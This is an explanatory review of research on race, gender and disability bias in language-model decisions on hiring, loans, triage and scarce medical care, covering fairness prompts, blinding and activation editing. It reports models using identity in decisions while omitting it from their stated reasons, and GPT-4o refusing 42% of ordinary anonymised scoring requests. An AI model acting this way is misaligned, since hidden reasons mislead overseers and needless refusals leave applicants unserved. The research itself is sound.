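A language model classified the conversations, and its labels agreed with human ones at least 98% of the time. Disability came up in 4.6% of conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The difference was larger among conversations about how people treat or perceive a group, where 22% fewer concerned disability than gender and 33% fewer concerned disability than race. Among conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, 34% fewer concerned disability than gender and 40% fewer concerned disability than race.

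The researchers then changed one candidate's label, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and used Olmo's internal activations to measure how far this pushed the model towards selecting that person. By the final layer of the larger Olmo model, alignment had shifted this effect by +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates. The amount of training text about equal standing follows the same order, with the most for race and the least for disability.

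That match is suggestive, but it involves three groups and one family of models. Across all the aligned models, women gained more than Black candidates, the opposite of the order in Olmo. A stronger test would be to add conversations about disability to the training data, align the model again and check whether its choices change.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that norms about disability are harder to generalise. The usual norm for race and gender is to treat people the same, whereas American disability law also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. A model that learned to ignore identity would not have learned how to handle adjustments, and a model that associated adjustments with expense might avoid disabled candidates.

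The effect of alignment also depended on the résumé's contents. Aligned models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, and women and Black candidates more credit for the same experience. When a résumé listed no work experience, alignment helped women and Black candidates less and hurt disabled candidates more. The aligned models' preference for women fell from 15% among candidates with experience to about 10% among those without, and the penalty for disability rose from 7% to 11%. The average penalty would therefore understate the disadvantage for a disabled person looking for a first job.

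### From favouring white men to favouring everyone else

Wang and colleagues compared their results for aligned models with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent matched applications to real employers between 2005 and 2020. On average, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, while the models gave them 9% more. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants from employers and 6% fewer from the models. Women received 4% more than men from employers and 13% more from the models.

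This comparison is rough because employers inferred race from a name, judged each application separately and could reject everyone, while the models read race in a labelled section of the résumé and had to choose one of two people. Results for employers also vary, and a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found a racial gap of only about 9%.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the method of that Fortune 500 experiment more closely. They wrote pairs of profiles that differed only in name for 6,006 real job adverts and asked 14 models for a yes or no on each applicant. Every model judged 24,024 pairs with one Black and one white name, and 13 also judged 48,048 pairs with one male and one female name.

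The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white names than for Black names, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Of the 12 later models tested on gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear difference.

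Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first reversed the prejudice in the training text and then, as methods improved, moved models towards neutrality. The reversal is clear, but only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, represents 2023, and it had also been through alignment training. The study included no pretrained-only versions, so it cannot separate the effect of alignment from other changes between generations.

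The evidence that models later moved to neutrality is weaker and comes mostly from OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4-mini had gaps of 0.14 points for race and 0.11 for gender. But the newest model in the study, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, and Qwen3.5 from February 2026 favoured them by 1.04.

Names can change individual decisions even when the racial gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the Black and white applicants in 1,775 pairs, a flip rate of 7.4%, but these cases favoured each group about equally often. Gemma-4-31B had a larger racial gap, 0.67 points in favour of Black names, but a flip rate of 2.3%. GPT-5.4-mini was therefore fairer than Gemma by demographic parity but less fair by counterfactual invariance.

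Decisions outside hiring lean in the same direction. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that change a model's decision but are missing from its stated reasons. They used a language model to propose candidate facts, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one fact, and compared the decisions of seven models on jobs, loans and university places. They excluded any fact that appeared in a model's stated reasons in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

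In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion with the same finances, though it rarely mentioned religion. In one pair that received different decisions, it treated one applicant's debts as too serious to overlook and the other's identical debts as acceptable.

Across six of the models, the researchers found 22 hidden gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 hidden biases about race, ethnicity or religion, all in favour of minorities. The 43 findings are not independent, because several often test the same thing in different ways. Claude's preference for women in hiring, for example, counts four times. The 22 gender results come from 12 combinations of model and task. Even so, it is striking that none went the other way. Most effects were between 2 and 6 points.

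The preference for minority names did not extend to all disadvantaged applicants. Given the same financial details, two Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 2 to 5 points more likely to approve a loan application in flawless English than one with errors. An immigrant who benefited from a minority name could therefore still be penalised for spelling mistakes.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

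In Rozado's experiments on 20 models, the models chose women 56.4% of the time when the choice brought a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage. When it brought a loss, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. These results give little sign that the models simply value women more than men, since such a preference would also protect women from losses. Ethnicity had almost no effect in either case. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models preferred women when they compared two résumés but not when they rated each one separately, so some contradictions between audits may come from the format of the test.

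Emergency medicine is a clearer exception. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed patients' gender in emergency cases and asked five models how urgently each patient needed care. Two of the models underestimated the urgency of women's cases more often than men's. When DeepSeek-V3.1's rating changed with the patient's gender, the change disadvantaged women 2.15 times as often as men. The same model favoured women by 2.12 points in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, so a hospital could not have predicted its behaviour in triage from its behaviour in hiring.

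The wording of a job advert can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Some adverts welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds, while others asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, which can be coded ways to exclude people.

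With the welcoming adverts, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and white candidates with the same qualifications averaged 7.16, a gap Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". With the coded adverts, the averages fell to 6.25 and 6.16. The researchers describe the steeper fall for Black candidates as a penalty, but it only removed almost all of their advantage, since white candidates still had the lowest average of the four groups tested.

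The gender gap did change direction. Women scored 0.42 points higher than men on adverts that stressed cooperation and 0.13 points lower on adverts that stressed competition. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. But the results suggest that alignment does not give a model one fixed preference, and that words like "diversity" in a prompt can bring out what it learned about groups.

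### Choosing between patients with equal need

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), a study of scarce medical help, reports the largest effects of identity. On 8 October 2025, Gandhi and Balas asked an OpenAI model, available through its API as gpt-5-chat-latest, to choose between two patients 30,618 times. The choices covered seven scenarios, including a place in a home monitoring programme, a faster specialist appointment and financial support from a hospital's foundation.

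The descriptions combined eight characteristics: age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, connections to the hospital's leaders, public profile and donation history. The prompt stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had to choose one patient and give each a priority score from 0 to 100.

The table compares patients who differ in one characteristic. The odds of selection are the chance that the model chooses a patient divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio above 1 means the characteristic makes selection more likely. The last column shows the change from a 50% chance of selection, averaged over both orders of presentation.

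| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Dishevelled | Casually dressed | 1.93 | +3.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
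| Large public following | Not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| Major donor | Not a donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | 0.06 | −19.5 |

The model favored Black patients and disadvantaged people with high-status jobs in all seven scenarios. In many hospitals, by contrast, rich and well-connected patients get faster care. When Gandhi and Balas repeated identical prompts, the model made its usual choice 92.9% of the time.

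The order of the patients also had a very large effect. The model chose the first-listed patient in 76.6% of all comparisons, and as many as 87.4% in one scenario. This explains why the odds ratios look so much larger than the changes in percentage points. An odds ratio of 8.07 would normally raise a 50% chance to 89%, but Black patients' chance rose only to 66%.

Suppose a model choosing between two identical patients picks the first 95% of the time. Now suppose the patients differ only in race, one Black and one white. If the Black patient is first, their chance of being picked rises only from 95% to over 99%, because it was already close to 100%. If the Black patient is second, it rises from 5% to about 30%. Their average chance across the two orders is about 65%. For a clinic that shows the model each pair in both orders, percentage points are the better guide to who would get help.

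Because the prompt described the patients as equally in need, the study measures how the model breaks ties, not how it weighs need against identity. A model that favours Indigenous patients in every tie might still always choose the sicker patient when need differs, or it might pass over sicker white patients. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues could measure such a trade-off because its candidates differed in qualifications, and it found that being a woman was worth about a year of education.

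The model also had no way to say that the patients were tied, ask a doctor, or suggest drawing lots. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that this probably made the effects larger than they would be in practice.

Tie-breaks can still decide many allocations. If the clinic's model rates need from 1 to 10 and 45 of the 200 patients get a 10, all 20 calls go to patients chosen by tie-break. The model may also give different scores to patients with equal need, which hides the tie. In the study, Indigenous patients' priority scores averaged 16.9 points higher than white patients', although the prompt listed the same need for both. A nurse who saw only the scores would reasonably assume that the Indigenous patients had more urgent needs.

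### A new bias or a defensible correction

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may overcorrect, so that a model trained to avoid harming disadvantaged groups ends up favouring them. They present this as a hypothesis that needs to be tested by comparing models before and after alignment. Wang and colleagues compared hiring decisions in this way, and their results partly support the hypothesis. Alignment strengthened the preference for women and Black candidates, but the pretrained models already leaned slightly the same way, so there was no visible prejudice against those groups for alignment to overcorrect. The pretrained models' choices were so noisy, however, that they are weak evidence of what those models had learned. Gandhi and Balas tested one aligned model and no pretrained version, and they warn against attributing their results to alignment.

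Whatever its cause, the preference needs a justification if it affects who gets a job or treatment. Its critics appeal to the principle of equal treatment. In their view, a man who loses an interview to an equally qualified woman because of his gender has been wronged, whatever happened to other men and women in the past. Gao and colleagues hold that a hiring model fails a basic requirement of fairness if it favours either group. Rozado calls this individual fairness, as opposed to group fairness, which sometimes allows different treatment to make outcomes more equal.

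Widespread use of these models in hiring would strengthen the critics' case. As Wang and colleagues note, a minority of employers account for much of the discrimination by humans, so an applicant can hope for better treatment elsewhere. But they found the preferences in their experiment in models from every developer they tested. If most employers screen with such models, a rejected applicant may face the same preference at the next employer.

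Defenders can reply that candidates with equal qualifications on paper are not always equally able. If employers respond to Black applicants a third less often, a Black candidate with five years of good experience may have had to be better than a white candidate with the same experience. Favouring the Black candidate could then reflect an accurate prediction of ability. Economists have found that human evaluators sometimes reason this way, and the extra credit that aligned models gave for the same skills resembles this reasoning. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate. A small preference at screening might also offset some of the discrimination applicants face later in interviews with humans.

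In medicine, the defence of the model's preferences is based on principles for allocating scarce care, not on predictions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists three common ones: produce the most benefit, treat people equally, and give priority to the worst off. If two patients would benefit equally, the first principle gives no reason to choose either, and the second supports drawing lots. The third might favour a patient from a group that has long had worse care, and no sicker patient would lose out. Gandhi and Balas accept that some of the model's preferences are defensible on this view.

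The models' preferences are harder to defend than the principle of giving priority to the worst off. In the employer experiments, women had no disadvantage to correct, yet they gained the most from aligned models. Disabled applicants faced the largest disadvantage from employers, and the models still penalised them. In the medical study, the model favoured dishevelled patients but ranked unemployed patients below people with hourly jobs, which is difficult to explain by that principle. One could defend its preference for 60-year-olds over 90-year-olds on the grounds that the younger patient has had less of a full life, but that is a different principle, and the model showed no clear preference for 30-year-olds over 60-year-olds.

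Nobody chose the size of these preferences either. Someone who supports extra priority for Indigenous patients might think that an 81% chance of being chosen over an equally sick white patient is too high, or that the chance should depend on the patient's own access to care. Gandhi and Balas mainly object that there is no stated rule a patient or doctor could examine and challenge.

A clinic persuaded by the case for priority could write such a rule itself, apply it only to ties and publish it. A clinic that preferred equal treatment could draw lots among tied patients. Either method would be easier to justify than choosing the patient listed first in the prompt, as the model did about three-quarters of the time.

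## Telling the model to be fair, and hiding who the person is

A clinic that distrusts its model's preferences usually cannot retrain the model, but it can change the model's input. It can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not consider race or gender". It can also remove names and group labels from each patient's note, which researchers call blinding. Both methods aim at equal treatment, so they should reduce bias in favor of a group as well as bias against it.

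Telling the model to be fair leaves the patient's name and gender in the text, where they still affect the model's computations. The model has to cancel out their influence on its answer, and it may correct too little or too much. Self-debiasing, in which a model reconsiders its own answers, had the same weakness.

Blinding is more reliable in one respect, because a model cannot react to words that have been removed. If two notes differ only in name and gender, blinding makes them identical. But the remaining text may contain proxies, which are facts that correlate with a person's group. A women's college on a résumé suggests the applicant's gender, a graduation year reveals their age, and a prescription for an oral contraceptive almost certainly means the patient is female.

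### Early results with fairness instructions

An early study at Anthropic made instructions look promising. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 decision scenarios, such as approving a mortgage or granting parole. A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers kept only those where "yes" was clearly good for the person. They then varied the person's age, gender and race, which gave 9,450 questions.

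Their discrimination score compares the log odds of a yes for each group with the log odds for a 60-year-old white man:

score = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p is the probability of a yes for a member of the group and p₀ is the probability for the white man. A score of zero means equal treatment, and a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial preferences were weaker when only a name suggested the person's race.

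Several additions to the prompt reduced both kinds of discrimination. One was a statement that the law forbade Claude to consider protected characteristics. Another was an explanation that Claude could see the full profile only because of a "technical quirk", with an instruction to decide as if the profile had been redacted. With either addition, the average score was about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to just under 54%. The new decisions were about 92% correlated with the old ones, so Claude was not just giving everyone the same answer.

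However, the questions had no correct answers, so the correlation cannot show whether the decisions were good. The study also tested only one model, now three years old, and described each person in a single paragraph.

A second set of early experiments, reported in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), was less encouraging. The tests came from a 2024 thesis and covered seven models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Adding a sentence that appealed to the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion and asked for unbiased evaluation did not consistently reduce bias. Neither did asking for reasons, which also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire at all.

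The measure of bias may have hidden some improvements. It was one minus the p-value of a statistical test, and with tens of thousands of answers, even a small gap can produce a p-value near zero. A prompt could therefore halve the gap while barely changing the measure. The prompt's wording may also matter, because the word "diversity" could lead a model to favour women, much as the welcoming job adverts described earlier were associated with higher scores for Black candidates.

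### Ignoring a name or removing it

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared an instruction with name removal on newer models. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, 12 with male names and 12 with female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance or healthcare. Candidates with female names had overall scores that averaged 0.162 points higher than those with male names, equivalent to an extra point for about one in six of them.

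The instruction, written in Japanese like the rest of the prompt, told the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. With this instruction, the average gap was 0.137 points. The estimated reduction in the main statistical analysis was 0.023 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval ran from an increase of 0.021 to a reduction of 0.068, so the instruction did not remove the bias but might have reduced it by as much as 40%. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found that fairness prompts are unreliable in realistic hiring contexts.

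In the alternative approach, a program replaced every name with a placeholder. Women's advantage in this comparison was 0.139 points with names, and removing the names cut it by 0.135 points. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the models got their information about gender almost entirely from the name.

That result was nearly inevitable, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Removing the name made the two prompts identical, so any remaining difference was due to chance. The models gave different scores to identical prompts about 17% of the time. The experiment shows that the program caught every name, but not how much a real woman's résumé would reveal about her gender after her name was removed.

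Replacing names with a placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of those requests, apparently because of its safety filter, so the researchers left the model out of this comparison. An employer would need a plan for applicants without a score. If its software ranked them last, it would reject them because their names had been removed to protect them.

### Four prompts for emergency triage

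In triage, a nurse decides how soon each emergency patient needs care. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for the least urgent. *EQUITRIAGE* tested both an instruction to be fair and blinding in triage, using a Boston hospital's records with invented names. It made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's name and gender.

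Five models rated the cases under four prompts, for a total of 374,275 ratings. The baseline prompt asked only for a rating. The fairness prompt told the model to use only clinical severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence the rating. The blind prompt left out the patient's name, age and gender. The last prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

Two measures matter here besides the flip rate. The undertriage ratio divides the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did, so 1 means that neither gender loses out more often. Agreement with the hospital's nurses is a weighted kappa:

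κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows how the fairness prompt changed each measure from the baseline.

| Model | Flip rate | Undertriage ratio, women to men | Agreement with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% → 11.7% | 1.34 → 1.10 | 0.598 → 0.601 |
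| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.3% | 2.15 → 2.12 | 0.535 → 0.510 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% → 38.1% | 1.11 → 0.80 | 0.458 → 0.417 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% → 34.3% | 0.92 → 1.05 | 0.496 → 0.431 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% → 48.9% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.436 → 0.372 |

The instruction reduced Gemini's bias, barely changed DeepSeek's, and increased GPT-4.1-Nano's. Combining the first two columns gives how many more women than men lost out in every 100 pairs. This number fell from 1.7 to 0.6 for Gemini and stayed above 4 for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1-Nano went from a negligible 0.5 against women to 4.2 against men, a bias about as large as DeepSeek's.

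Blinding had very different effects.

| Model | Flip rate | Undertriage ratio, women to men | Agreement with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% → 0.5% | 1.34 → 1.22 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.9% | 2.15 → 1.00 | 0.535 → 0.446 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% → 4.8% | 1.11 → 0.99 | 0.458 → 0.417 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% → 13.5% | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.496 → 0.456 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% → 63.5% | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.436 → 0.208 |

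Blinding worked most clearly for Gemini. Its flips almost disappeared with little loss of agreement, and its remaining ratio of 1.22 comes from fewer than 50 pairs. Once the name, age and gender are removed, both members of a pair are the same text, so any remaining flip is the model giving two different answers to the same question. This is a simpler explanation for the other models' flip rates than the one in *EQUITRIAGE*, which treats them as a sign that blinding works for some models and not others.

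On this reading, blinding removed all of DeepSeek's gender bias, and the remaining 11.9% is noise that favours neither gender. Nemotron has a much worse problem than gender bias, because it gave different ratings to identical cases nearly two-thirds of the time. A patient's place in the queue would therefore depend heavily on luck.

Noise also makes the baseline flip rates, from 9.9% to 43.8%, hard to interpret. The study checked repeatability only for Gemini, which changed its rating in 2 of 499 repeated cases. The other models' flips could be mostly noise, so the direction of the flips is better evidence of bias than their number. Flips also jumped when Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano received the fairness prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that the prompt drew their attention to demographics, but it may just have made their ratings less stable. Rating each case twice with the prompt would help distinguish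 these explanations.

Effective blinding requires knowing which words cause the bias. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender words gave an undertriage ratio of 1.57, while swapping one name for another of the same gender gave 1.02. A hospital that deleted names but left "59-year-old female" in the note would therefore have kept much of the problem. In the Japanese résumés, however, the name was the only clue.

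Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the nurses in all five models, by amounts ranging from 0.13 for Mistral to 0.59 for Gemini. Gemini rated 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent, so its ratings no longer helped anyone decide whom to treat first. Flip rates rose to between 47% and 64% in the other four models. *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that models asked to list risks treat each one as a reason to rate the patient as more urgent. Gemini's drop might also come partly from how software extracted the rating from a long answer with numbered steps. None of the five models was trained to reason before answering, so the result may not apply to models that are.

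### How a calibrated model can undertriage women

DeepSeek rated women as less urgent than matched men far more often than the reverse, yet its ratings were almost perfectly calibrated by gender. Among patients it placed at level 2, the hospital admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. The largest difference at any level was 1.3 percentage points.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. Take 1,000 patients and write a male and a female version of each. Suppose the model puts 500 of the male versions at level 2, where 60% of patients need admission, and 500 at level 3, where 40% do. It rates the female versions the same way, except that it puts 44 of them at level 3 instead of level 2. Half of these 44 borderline patients need admission.

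| | Male versions | Female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Number at level 2 | 500 | 456 |
| Share of level 2 who need admission | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Number at level 3 | 500 | 544 |
| Share of level 3 who need admission | 40.0% | 40.8% |

The admission rates differ by at most one point, so an auditor would call the model well calibrated, even though 44 women would wait longer than men with the same condition. Calibration compares the outcomes of people who received the same rating, and moving a few borderline patients barely changes those averages. The matched pairs reveal the bias because they test for counterfactual invariance, which means that a patient's rating would stay the same if only their gender changed.

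The design of the study also made good calibration likely. Both versions of a case describe the same real patient, with the same outcome, and DeepSeek gave both versions the same rating in 88% of pairs. Most of the outcomes being compared were therefore identical. Calibration could look worse among real men and women, whose illnesses and notes differ. Chouldechova's equation does not explain the result, because the matched groups had equal base rates.

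Averages also don't show where the bias is most dangerous. Among the pairs of chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman's case less urgent in 91 and the man's less urgent in 10.

### Ratings that change despite the instruction

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on records of 352 children's emergency visits. Every prompt told the model to rate clinical severity and ignore certain facts, including race, language, insurance and housing. The researchers added one fact at a time to a case and compared the new rating with the original.

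To account for noise, the researchers first ran each case five times. They dropped one model whose answers varied wildly, and seven of the remaining nine gave the same answers every time. Adding the child's race or language changed the nine models' ratings in 5% to 72% of tests. Large models and models trained on medical text were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest, changed its rating in 53% of these tests, and MedGemma-27B-Text, a medical model, had the worst result.

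Some of the change in ratings comes from adding any text at all. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, adding "White" changed 16% of ratings and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19%. The difference between categories measures bias better than either figure does, and for race in this model it was small.

Housing had a large effect. When the researchers added that a child had stable housing, Qwen lowered the urgency in 18% of cases and raised it in under 1%. When they added that the child was homeless or had unstable housing, it raised the urgency in 16% and lowered it in about 3%. The prompt had told the model to ignore housing, though some people might welcome extra priority for homeless children. The audit did not test the prompt without this instruction, so it cannot show whether the instruction helped a little or not at all.

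The most stable model was a version of Qwen that the researchers fine-tuned on about 117,000 triage cases with nurses' ratings. Race or language changed its answer in 5% of tests, compared with 19% for the original. It still raised the urgency in every case when the added text said the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. But not every clinic can fine-tune a model, and a model trained on nurses' ratings can also learn the nurses' biases.

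### What still reveals the group

A model can still work out a person's group after the label is removed. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, gave models transcripts of psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers role-playing a meeting with a neighbour or a complaint to a landlord. GPT-4 guessed the speaker's race correctly 75% of the time in the first scene and 79% in the second, where chance was 50%. Llama 3 was right about 60% of the time, and Claude 3 declined to guess. Newer models may well guess better. But a model that can guess a patient's race does not necessarily use the guess when it rates the patient.

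A proxy can also produce unequal results even when the model infers nothing about race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026), GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients whom nurses had rated equally urgent. A model that treats ambulance arrivals as more urgent will therefore tend to favour white patients.

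Suppose the clinic has a quota of 20 calls and 100 patients in each of two groups, with equal need. The notes mention an ambulance for 40 patients in group a and 25 in group b. If the model ranks these 65 patients first, in random order, group a can expect about 12 of the calls and group b about 8. Deleting race from the notes would change nothing, because race played no part in the ranking.

This experiment shows that proxies change ratings, but it doesn't show how much bias would remain after blinding, because Zhang left each patient's race, gender and age in the prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* nevertheless cites it as evidence that proxies make blinding ineffective. The biography classifiers described earlier are a closer test of blinding, since their disparities persisted after researchers removed pronouns and shrank when researchers deleted more gendered words.

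A clinic could keep deleting proxies in the same way, but many of them also contain information it needs. A list of medications may suggest a patient's sex or age, but it also shows their illnesses. Arrival by ambulance may mean that a patient had no car, or that they could not stand up.

Blinding also makes the usual test of fairness uninformative. Two versions of a note that differ only in name and gender become identical, so a consistent model has a flip rate of zero no matter how unequal its list is. The clinic has to check the list itself, which it can do by keeping group membership in a separate file that the model never reads and counting, for each group, how many people reach the top 20 and how many who need a call are left out.

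### When the model needs to know

Hiding a patient's group is wrong when the group affects what care the patient needs. The triage rules in Zhang's prompt put a possible ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) at level 2. A model cannot apply that rule to a patient with abdominal pain if nothing in the prompt shows that the patient could be pregnant. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded obstetric cases because changing the patient's gender in them would make no sense, so its results probably understate the harm blinding would do in a real emergency department.

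Age is relevant more often. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patient over 90 is much more likely to die within a year than a younger one, so a model that predicts different risks for them is not necessarily biased. The blind version in *EQUITRIAGE* removed age along with name and gender, which may partly explain why its agreement with nurses fell.

Aljohani and colleagues hold that facts such as race, insurance and housing should not change an urgency rating unless they affect the patient's clinical condition or the history available to staff. For example, needing an interpreter does not make chest pain more serious, but it may mean the note leaves out symptoms. They also accept that a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning or a fear of violence at home can justify a different rating.

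An instruction can be wrong in the same way. The fairness prompt in *EQUITRIAGE* instructed models not to let age or gender influence their judgement. Taken literally, this would rule out the question about pregnancy. Aljohani and colleagues allowed an exception for facts that directly change clinical urgency, which is more sensible medically but leaves the model to decide when the exception applies.

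A fact can also matter at one stage but not another. The model may not need a patient's language to rank patients, but the nurse who makes the call does, so the clinic can hide it from the model and show it to the nurse. For sex and age, the clinic could have the model rate old notes with and without the information, then compare both lists with what the patients turned out to need. If hiding sex makes the model miss more women who needed a call, it harms those women even though it improves the result on the flip test.

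## Removing race and gender signals inside the model

Deleting a name from a patient's note leaves other clues to the patient's race or gender in the text. A clinic that runs the model on its own computers can instead leave the note unchanged and cancel the model's internal signal for race or gender while the model processes the note.

### Concepts as directions

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in each of its layers. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 18 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token, so a token's activations at each layer are a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions.

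A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. To find it, researchers average the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did this for expertise, using sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" in one set and statements by beginners in the other. When they had Gemma-2 2B screen résumés, it recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% with the expertise direction added to its activations, and 24.8% with it subtracted. The direction therefore affects the model's decisions, at least when researchers add or subtract it.

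### Affine concept editing, step by step

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, developed affine concept editing to control whether a model refuses a request. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, adapted the method to race and gender. Their version has four steps, which they carry out separately for each layer.

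1. Average the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Find the direction that separates the groups. Divide the difference between the averages by σ, the standard deviation of each number in the list, so that numbers that always vary widely do not dominate: d = (r₊ − r₋)/(σ + ε). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Then rescale d to length 1 and call the result u.
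3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩), where ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends in direction u.
4. While the model is running, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

To edit race and gender together, the program subtracts one such correction for each attribute at every token in every layer. The model's weights stay the same.

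For example, a model with only two numbers per token might have group averages of (8, 7) and (2, 3), with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing each number by its standard deviation gives (3, 4), and rescaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The projections of the two averages onto u are 10.4 and 3.6, so the midpoint is b = 7.

Suppose the same résumé produces (9, 7) with a man's name and (6, 3) with a woman's. The first extends 11 along u, so the edit subtracts 4u. The second extends 6, so the edit adds 1u. Both become (6.6, 3.8), so the rest of the model can no longer distinguish them. The table compares this edit with deletion (the projection described earlier) and steering.

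| Method | (9, 7) becomes | (6, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Affine editing: move to the midpoint | (6.6, 3.8) | (6.6, 3.8) |
| Deletion: set the extent along u to zero | (2.4, −1.8) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Steering: subtract 4u from everything | (6.6, 3.8) | (3.6, −0.2) |

Steering moves both groups' activations by the same amount, so the difference between them remains. Deletion removes the difference but puts the activations far from either group's average, where the model may never have operated. Marshall and colleagues point out that zero is rarely a neutral value for an activation. In one of their models, deleting the refusal direction produced nonsense, while affine editing produced fluent text. Karvonen and Marks also found that Google's Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers after deletion.

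Real pairs of résumés also differ in directions other than u, and the edit does not remove those differences. Even in the example, the group averages remain apart after the edit, at (5.96, 4.28) and (4.04, 5.72), because the scaling in step 2 tilts u away from the line between them. A simple classifier could still use that remaining difference to guess someone's group.

Concept erasure, an older line of research, aims to make group membership impossible to recover from a model's activations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that this often means neutralising many dimensions at once, which can make the activations less useful for other tasks. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, even if the activations still encoded them.

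### Anti-bias prompts in a more realistic test

Karvonen and Marks first tested whether instructions in the prompt could prevent race and gender bias. They gave 111 real information technology résumés names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness.

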